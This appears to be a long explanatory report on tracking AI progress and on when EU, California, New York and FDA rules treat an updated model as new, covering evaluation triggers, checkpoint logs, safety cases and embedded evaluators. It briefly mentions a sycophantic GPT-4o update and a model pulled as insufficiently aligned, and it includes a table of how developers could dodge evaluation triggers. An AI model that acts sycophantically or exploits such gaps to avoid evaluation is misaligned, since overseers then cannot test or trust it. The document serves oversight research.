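Outside reviewers found Anthropic's earlier evidence about its own automation weak. The company's February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument relied partly on the staff survey that METR criticised in May.

METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say that a model couldn't replace a researcher, up to 18% of all staff could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. Counting a missing answer as a sixteenth "no" makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is.

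METR also objected that the report overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. The index handles this better because it has several levels between no AI and full autonomy, and the growth from 1% to 26% happened entirely below AL5. A survey that asked only whether Claude could replace a researcher might have gotten the answer "no" in both months.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

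### OpenAI's different number

Campbell reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce its index and have third parties validate it. The OpenAI and Google figures discussed here measure other things. OpenAI's success rates don't show how much of the research its agents do, since an agent could succeed at half of its tasks even if people gave it only 5% of the work. Alphabet's figure, that AI generates half of Google's new code, covers only coding, and much of that code has nothing to do with AI research.

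OpenAI has also published a measure of its models that doesn't depend on product names. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should compare how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. The measure is log-perplexity, an average over the $N$ tokens of a text that the model hasn't seen:

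$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and more than 45% for the right token. OpenAI can calculate the score for any checkpoint, and Pachocki expects it to stay informative for longer than most benchmarks.

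This measure would have missed much past progress, though. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's gains in between came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason. Someone tracking only this measure would have seen almost no progress during the acceleration of 2024. Scores have improved again since GPT-5.3, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

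Comparing companies is difficult because each one cuts text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log probability of −1,000. If one company's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 900, the first model scores 1.00 and the second 1.11. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem, but the companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

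## When the law counts a changed model as a new one

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish those measures and could stop at any time. The law requires AI companies to report other things, usually when they release a new model or change an existing one enough. A company that updates its model every day therefore has to work out when the changed model counts as new.

The European Union treats a model as the same model however often its maker retrains it, and expects the maker to keep the model's risk assessment up to date. California requires a report when a company releases a "substantially modified version" of a model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a series of changes before the maker makes them.

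### One model for life

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the companies that develop models capable of many different tasks and offer them in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission enforces these duties and will follow its own interpretation.

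On that reading, a model's life begins when the provider starts the large pretraining run. It remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because providers compress, merge and retrain models so often that it is hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) concludes that a provider's own later work never creates a new model.

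Product names therefore don't match what the law counts as separate models. GPT-4o was one model through all its updates. Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 would probably count as one model too, since Cursor made the second by adding reinforcement learning to the same pretrained network. Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which OpenBrain trains from a copy of Agent-3, is harder to classify. It is a new model if that training amounts to a new large pretraining run. The Commission describes such a run as the foundational one that builds general capabilities, but doesn't say how much data or computing power further training must use to count as one.

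A provider's duties last as long as the model does, so updating the model doesn't end them. The provider has to keep the technical documentation current. If the model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing that risk. The Commission suggests combining continuous measures with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

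Small updates can also push a model into the systemic-risk category, because the Act presumes systemic risk once total training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ operations. Suppose a provider has used $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations and each update adds $10^{22}$, about a thousandth as much. The 51st update takes the total over the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross it. If the provider plans all the updates in advance, the notification could be due before the first one.

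A model that customers never use can also count as being on the EU market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service the provider sells, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It isn't clear whether a model that only helps to build the next model is "essential". One could argue that the next model wouldn't exist without it, but the Act also excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

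### When another company makes the changes

The Commission says a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

If the original model took $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, the limit is $2 \times 10^{24}$. Another firm that uses $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to retrain it becomes the provider of the modified model. If the original provider had done the same retraining, the law would still count the result as its old model, even if its weights were identical to the other firm's.

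Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, so by this test Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2 in the EU if its own training used more than a third of the compute Moonshot used to train K2.5. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is fixed at a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other.

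The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider. Most modifiers that do become providers have to document only what they changed. But one that becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission and meet the extra duties for such models.

The test is written for a single modification. If a firm makes 100 small modifications of $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations each, none comes close to the limit of $2 \times 10^{24}$, but together they exceed it by 50%. The Commission gives no rule for adding them up. Under the general standard, a significant change in the model, the firm should probably do so.

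### What sets off a report under the Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet the duties on systemic risk. Companies can choose whether to sign it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

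Signatories promise to keep testing each model throughout its life. Each company sets its own triggers for quick, often automated tests and has to justify them in its safety framework. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, more computing power per answer or new tools. A company could therefore schedule tests without relying on version names, for example every Monday or whenever training compute has grown by 1%.

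Full assessments are less frequent. A company must complete one, and write a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, before it first puts a model on the EU market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code gives the example of a material change in the model's capabilities, whether from further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before the change reaches the market.

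A company must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

Companies send these reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, within five business days of confirming an update. Each update carries a date, a version number for the report and a log of what changed. The report must also describe the versions of the model in use, compare their test scores, and cover the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI systems to do so.

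The AI Office could therefore calculate a rate of progress from successive reports, as long as the company repeated the same tests. The public will usually learn much less, because companies only have to publish summaries, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### California's undefined phrase

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. As in the EU, the total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer does later.

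A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one (Mayer Brown, 2025). The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

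SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't need a framework, so they don't have to write down how they make that decision.

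An earlier California law about training data uses a similar phrase and, unlike SB 53, defines it. That law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court could borrow this definition for SB 53, but nothing in SB 53 requires it to. The definition also doesn't specify whether "materially" applies to each update or to a series of updates.

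A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes in writing. The duty continues even if the developer releases nothing for a year, so it is the part of SB 53 best suited to models that stay inside the company. But the public can't see the summaries, and requiring a summary of "any assessment" does little to establish how often the developer must assess the risk.

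### How New York differs

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter, but the legislature rewrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as closely following California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

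Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and the same trigger for a transparency report. Companies that only build applications on someone else's model are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that New York also leaves it to developers to explain when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

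New York has an easier way to settle what the phrase means. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that can make rules to implement the Act. The office could presumably tell developers to compare each update with the last version they reported on.

Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and normally 15 days in California. If an unaffiliated company has modified the model, the original developer may say in its incident report what it doesn't know, according to the New York governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

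### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Makers of medical software have had a similar problem for years. A maker generally needs a new FDA submission to change a device the agency has already allowed onto the market if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its software every month could spend much of its time preparing submissions.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then make any change covered by the plan without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

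- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with the results an update must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on new X-rays and support for two named brands of scanner. The protocol requires the company to test each update on 2,000 X-rays not used in training, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. An update must find at least 360 of those and raise no more than 224 false alarms on the other 1,600.

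| Version | Collapsed lungs found | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally approved | 368 | 192 | On the market |
| Retrained on 10,000 more X-rays | 376 | 192 | Release without a new submission |
| Retrained to find more cases | 380 | 256 | Don't release, too many false alarms |
| Supports one of the named scanners | 372 | 208 | Release without a new submission |
| Also looks for tumours | 372 | 200 | Outside the plan, so submit it to the FDA |

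The tumour detector meets both limits, but those limits only concern collapsed lungs. Detecting tumours is also a new medical use for the software, and the FDA expects changes made under a plan to stay within the device's existing intended use.

The limits are fixed numbers, which prevents slow decline. If the plan instead let the share of collapsed lungs the software finds drop by 0.1 percentage points with each update, that share could fall from 92% to 82% after 100 updates. With a fixed minimum of 360 out of 400, it can't fall below 90% on the test, however many updates the maker releases.

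Frequent updates make it more likely that one will pass by luck, though. An update that would find only 89% of collapsed lungs in the long run has about a 29% chance of finding at least 360 of 400. If the maker tests five such updates, each on fresh X-rays, the chance that at least one passes is about 82%. A maker that plans to test hundreds of updates would need a larger test or a stricter pass mark.

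### One hundred updates in a quarter

These rules can give very different answers for the same model. Imagine a large American AI company that has signed the EU's Code and sells its best model in Europe, California and New York. It completes its assessments and reports on 31 December 2026, then releases 100 evenly spaced updates over the 90 days to the end of March.

At the start of the year, the model solves 20% of tasks that require finding and exploiting flaws in software. Each update adds 0.3 percentage points, so by the end of March it solves 50%. The company considers a change of five points material. In its December report, it argued that the risks were acceptable as long as the score stayed below 40%.

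Nobody could tell by testing one update whether it had changed anything. On a test of 1,000 tasks, the margin of error on a score is about three points either way, ten times the gain from one update. The company can detect the growth only by comparing the current model with a much earlier one.

| Rules | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Quick tests | At its own trigger points, such as every Monday |
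| EU Code | Full assessment and updated report | Before update 17 or update 67, depending on the reading |
| EU Code | Routine report update | By the end of June, if no earlier update has reset the six months |
| California and New York | Transparency report | With update 17, with update 67 or not at all, depending on the company's definition |
| California | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Once for the quarter, or on an agreed schedule |
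| FDA-style plan with a 40% limit | New submission | Before update 67 |

In the EU, all 100 updates belong to one model. Whether the company needs a new assessment under the Code depends on whether the December report still justifies the risks, so it makes sense to compare updates with the model in that report. Update 17 takes the total gain to 5.1 points, which the company considers material. It would need a new assessment before releasing that update, around 16 January, and another after each further gain of five points, for a total of five assessments in the quarter. If each takes three weeks, the five would take 15 weeks, longer than the quarter. The company would have to release updates more slowly or improve its assessment process.

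However, the company could argue that its December report already allowed for growth up to 40%. The Code requires such reports to describe their safety margins and the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. On this reading, the company needs a new assessment only before update 67, which takes the score to 40.1% in early March. The Code doesn't settle which reading is right, since it also gives a material change in capabilities as an example of grounds for updating a report.

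The company might also notice the change too late if it runs its quick tests only once a week. It releases nearly eight updates a week, so several could reach users after the score passes the limit but before the next test.

One exception to the six-month rule lets a company skip a routine update if it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month. This company has a more capable version almost every day, but its case for claiming the exception indefinitely would be weak, because the Commission regards all the versions as one model that is already on the market, and the Code's drafters asked for readings that serve its purpose. However, the Code also says that "model" can mean a single version where the context requires it, so the wording doesn't completely rule out the claim.

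In California, the answer depends mainly on the company's own framework:

| The company's definition of "substantially modified" | Reports in the quarter | First report |
|---|---|---|
| Five points above the previous update | 0 | None |
| Five points above the last version reported on | 5 | Update 17, mid-January |
| Twenty points above the last version reported on | 1 | Update 67, early March |
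| A new product name | 0 | None |

The first and last definitions let the model go from 20% to 50% without any report. A regulator could object that the model has obviously been substantially modified, regardless of the framework's definition, because it has become two and a half times as good at exploiting software. The company could reply that it had consistently followed its published method and that the legislature left the choice of method to developers. New York's rules would lead to the same argument unless its new office defines the phrase.

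The quarterly summary doesn't solve this, because it covers internal use. If the company assesses the risks of its own staff using the model, the Office of Emergency Services will get a summary of that assessment, but it may learn nothing about the risks of selling the same model to customers.

The law is even less clear about changes to the harness. The company could leave the weights alone and raise the score by 30 points with better memory and tools, much as a different harness did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The EU's Code explicitly covers new tools. SB 53 refers to a modified version of a model without specifying whether the same weights in a better harness count as one.

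The FDA doesn't regulate this model, because software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical use. But suppose the company had agreed on a similar plan with an AI regulator, allowing further training as long as the score on this test stayed below 40%. The company could release the first 66 updates without asking for approval again. Update 67 would need a new submission, and the company couldn't avoid this by comparing each update with the one before.

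### Why the plan fits an X-ray reader better

The X-ray software has one stated use, so the maker and the FDA can work out in advance most of the ways an update might harm patients. The new version might miss more collapsed lungs, raise more false alarms or work badly with a new scanner. Retraining it on more X-rays won't give it unrelated abilities, such as writing malware.

Nobody can list every ability that further training might give a general model. The plan with the 40% limit would catch a model that had become too good at exploiting software. If the same updates also made the model much better at manipulating people, the plan would catch that only if it included a test for manipulation. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

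Gao and colleagues found that training a model on one skill can also change its answers on unrelated subjects. Those changes may not be new abilities, but it isn't safe to assume that training on code changes only coding. Companies could test for a much wider range of abilities after each update, though this would take longer and still miss anything outside the tests.

Customers make the problem harder because they can give a general model new tools and tasks after its developer has finished testing it. A hospital may misuse an X-ray reader too, but the reader's instructions specify the patients, images and purpose it is meant for. For a general model, a regulator could approve a plan for known dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and require a fresh assessment when the model shows an ability the plan doesn't cover.

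Someone would also need the authority to reject such a plan. The FDA can reject a maker's tests and limits before the first update reaches patients. The EU's AI Office receives a company's framework, but the company doesn't need the office to approve it before releasing a model. In California, a developer only has to publish its framework and follow it.

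## Monitoring that does not wait for a release

A company that makes software that reads X-rays sends every update to hospitals, so each release is an obvious time to test it. A developer that keeps a general model in-house, or changes it every day, has no such obvious time, so monitors need some other trigger for a new evaluation or report.

### Five triggers and how to get around them

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a company could avoid it |
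|---|---|---|---|
| Date, such as every month | Slow drift from any cause | A jump between two dates | Submit an older checkpoint, or finish a big run just after the date |
| Training compute, such as every doubling | Large runs, before anyone knows what the model can do | Better methods, tools and harnesses | Split a run, or spend the compute on generating training data |
| Measured capability, such as a gain of five index points | Improvement from any source, if the test covers it | Abilities outside the test or above its ceiling | Test half-heartedly, or compare each checkpoint only with the one before |
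| Internal access, such as first use by staff | Strong models that never reach the public | Changes after access begins | Call the use "testing" |
| AI's share of research, such as 50% | A possible cause of acceleration, before the results appear | Acceleration from other causes | Reclassify the tasks |

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. But at METR's estimated rate of 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gain about as much in six months as they used to in a year. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Their report, which language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, recommends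 tracking several indicators in real time.

A company that knows the date of an evaluation can prepare for it. An evaluator could prevent much of this by picking the date at random and testing whatever model the company's staff are using that day.

A company knows how much compute it is using before it knows what the model can do. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute treats better methods as extra computing power, so a method that gets twice as much out of each chip doubles it even if the number of operations stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the current acceleration. Adjusting for better methods relies on measurements of how well models perform, so this trigger doesn't remove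 the need for tests.

Rules based on capability are older than most of these proposals. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the usual form, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model has a given capability, and delays training or release if the safeguards aren't ready. Nobody knows whether the model has the capability until somebody tests it, so the developer still needs a rule about when to test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older overview, found that companies typically planned tests during training, before deployment, and after deployment.

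Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed a capability trigger for the whole industry in his post on perplexity. Developers would agree on a score and promise not to go beyond it until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what those will be, and the proposal is attractive because a limit on a general score doesn't require anyone to guess the next dangerous ability.

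But the limit wouldn't constrain gains from reasoning, which perplexity misses. Pachocki also points out that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that small improvements near it would mean larger leaps in intelligence. The limit would also be unfair because companies split text into tokens differently. According to Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit than they really were. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date.

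Internal access matters most when a company has not released its best models. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats claims reported by Axios that some unreleased models are far more capable than public ones. However, dprkay's comparison put two such models from Anthropic only about three weeks ahead. Company rules have covered internal models unevenly. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applied its risk assessments to released models but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

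In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a stricter system, in which a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another to move to external deployment. However, staff already "train, test, and use" models at the research stage, inside sandboxes with no live internet access, so a model could in principle do a lot of AI research before anyone counted it as deployed. OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, used a similar definition of deployment to get around its promise to the British institute.

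Sarma and colleagues suggest that decision-makers revisit their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, or if it can complete software projects of several weeks by itself. By August, Anthropic had passed 50% if work Claude did under close direction counts, but not if only work Claude led counts. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would count only the work AI led, and could reasonably defend that choice.

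It makes sense to test whenever any of these triggers goes off, because a company would have to get around all of them at once to avoid a test. A company that split a training run, for example, would still be tested at the end of the month.

### How much frequent testing helps

Testing more often also gives a better estimate of the rate of progress, but less so than one might hope. As an illustration, suppose a model improves by 15 index points a year and each test has an independent error of 1 point. The difference between two tests then has an error of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ points. For the expected gain to be twice that, the tests must be $d$ days apart, where

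$$15 \times \frac{d}{365} = 2\sqrt{2}, \quad \text{so } d \approx 69$$

Even then, chance could easily hide the gain, because in half of all such pairs of tests the measured gain would be smaller than twice the error.

Now suppose the evaluator tests once a week for 12 weeks, which makes 13 tests, and fits a straight line through the scores. The standard error of the line's slope is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{182}} \approx 0.074 \text{ points a week} \approx 3.9 \text{ points a year}$$

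Here $t_i$ is the week of each test and $\bar{t}$ is the average week. The 95% range for the yearly rate would be about 7 to 23 points. The evaluator would probably notice if the true rate doubled from one quarter to the next, but usually couldn't distinguish a 40% increase, to 21 points a year, from noise.

| Schedule | Number of tests | Standard error of the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests 12 weeks apart | 2 | 6.1 points |
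| Weekly for 12 weeks | 13 | 3.9 points |
| Daily for 12 weeks | 85 | 1.6 points |
| Weekly for 25 weeks | 26 | 1.4 points |

Evaluators need fewer tests if they spread them over a longer period. Twenty-six weekly tests over 25 weeks give a slightly better estimate than 85 daily tests over 12 weeks, though the evaluator gets it three months later.

These figures are optimistic, because real tests share errors. If the benchmarks always score 3 points too high, the error cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from another. But a shared error that grows over time doesn't cancel, and this could happen if the developer's training data gradually comes to resemble the benchmark questions or its engineers tune the harness for them.

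Suppose such drift typically adds or removes 1 point over the 12 weeks. That is equivalent to an error of 4.3 points a year, which repeating the same test can't reduce. The combined error is then 5.8 points a year with weekly tests and 4.6 with daily ones, so testing seven times as often cuts the error by only about a fifth. New questions that the developer hasn't seen would help more. Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks with new questions every month and private test sets under strict access controls.

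A 1-point standard error is also smaller than trackers can currently achieve. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points, which would double the wait between two tests to about 138 days.

### A logbook for unnamed checkpoints

To use any of these schedules, an evaluator needs to know exactly what the company tested each time. The company would have to keep a record for each checkpoint, like these two invented ones:

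| | Checkpoint 0412 | Checkpoint 0977 |
|---|---|---|
| Date saved | 4 January 2027 | 15 March 2027 |
| Parent checkpoint | 0398 | 0412 |
| Compute added since the parent | $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations | $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations |
| Harness | Build 12 | Build 14 |
| Test conditions | High effort, three attempts, no internet | High effort, three attempts, no internet |
| Index score | 160 | 165 |
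| Copy of the weights kept | Yes | Yes |

The model's score rose 5 points in 70 days, a rate of 26 points a year, but the harness also changed between the tests. Because the company kept the old weights, the evaluator can rerun checkpoint 0412 with build 14, and it scores 162. The gain from training was therefore 3 points, or about 16 a year. Without the old weights, nobody could have separated the two effects. The company should also archive old harnesses, in case the evaluator needs to run a newer checkpoint with an older build.

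The parent entry is necessary because training can branch. A company might train one copy of a model on biology and another on programming, and plotting their scores as a single line would produce a zigzag that matches neither model's progress. If engineers merge two models, the record must list both parents. The added compute shows whether a gain came from a much larger run or from a better method.

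Storage isn't much of an obstacle. Weekly full copies of a model the size of Agent-2 would take up 156 terabytes a year, which is little for a company that runs data centres. On the days in between, the company could save just the changes to the weights, which are much smaller. Security is a bigger concern, because a thief could steal any of the copies.

Outsiders also need some assurance that the company hasn't edited the records or swapped the weights. On the day it saves a checkpoint, the company could give evaluators a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights. If anyone later changed a single weight, the code would no longer match. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends similar protection for transcripts of what its agents do, keeping them in write-once storage so that nobody can alter them afterwards.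 A hash doesn't prove that the company recorded every checkpoint, though, so evaluators would also need to compare the log with records of how the company used its computers.

### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea earlier, to training, and admits that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

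The procedure has several steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The team responsible for the run explains how it will prevent misaligned behaviour, contain the model and monitor it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
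3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, the company starts a plan to pause every run the problem affects.

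The automatic pause doesn't need a release, a version name or a meeting. The dissent report is also useful because it gives somebody the job of disagreeing. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses time and money when a veto is used. The guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the case. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so the use of a model after that training needs separate rules.

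A safety case is an argument about risk and doesn't give a rate of progress, but the team needs up-to-date test results to make the argument. If the team used the same tests every time, successive cases would provide the dates and scores needed to calculate that rate.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal might not be enough but would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it.

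### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes his three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of their own employees. Second, the companies would coordinate, with help from democratic governments, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

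Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff, don't have to wait for the company to decide that a model is ready for testing. The six can ask colleagues which checkpoint the researchers are using that week.

The evaluators can't see customer data or legally privileged information, and they normally can't see model architecture either. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

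METR is the only organisation with this much access so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Those at the top level have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, as it did with the study of acceleration.

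### What companies had done by December

Much of the plan was still a promise by the beginning of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's periodic risk reports | Published in February and August, with outside reviews by METR |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Six METR employees at work |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised in September, with terms under discussion in October |
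| OpenAI's safety cases | Introduced, according to OpenAI in November |
| Standards shared between companies | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards body for early 2027 |
| A common limit on perplexity | Proposed, with no number |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps improve the next | On trial |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposed |
| A speed limit agreed between governments | Proposed |

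The entry for OpenAI's evaluators is based on Reuters reporting, carried by CNA, that OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. The evidence for OpenAI's safety cases is the company's own statement, which shows that it has adopted the process but not how well the process works.

The last three waits and limits in the table come from or build on Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, except the limit on speed between governments, which he had raised in September. Anthropic had also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a step that outsiders can date more easily. It did this to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if the improvements weren't good enough by then. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期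 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued in the meantime.

### The case for looking inside

CSET held a workshop in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some participants expected the automation of AI research to lead to rapid progress, while others expected progress to level off. They broadly agreed that an explosive acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it.

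CSET argues for continuing visibility because companies use new models in their own research before releasing them. As AI does more of that research, people may understand less of it and have less time to react, and the gap between internal and public models may widen. In the worst case, AI research speeds up enormously in secret and the rest of the world finds out only when the resulting systems start to act outside the company, so people who monitor only releases are warned too late.

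CSET therefore wants governments and researchers to collect existing indicators more systematically and develop new ones. Its report notes that the early transparency laws don't focus on the automation of AI research. But it also concedes that better data may not settle the argument. If automated coding increases, someone who expects a plateau can reply that the remaining tasks are the hard ones, while an optimist about self-improvement can see the start of an explosion.

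That is a good reason to be modest about what monitoring can predict, but a weaker objection to measuring what has already happened. Even people who disagree about what will happen next year can use a measured doubling in the rate of progress to decide how often to test.

### Secrets, costs and independence

Companies object most strongly to losing trade secrets. The details that best explain a model's risks, such as how a company trained it, may also be the most useful to a competitor. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's perplexity scores would show competitors where the company stood, and published them anyway. Embedded evaluators are a compromise because they see the sensitive material while the public gets only their conclusions.

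Monitoring also takes money and computing power. OpenAI's system for checking what its models do adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Testing a few checkpoints a month would presumably cost far less than checking every action. The burden on small companies is harder to judge. Revenue thresholds like California's are meant to exempt them from some duties, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether this spares them the cost of compliance.

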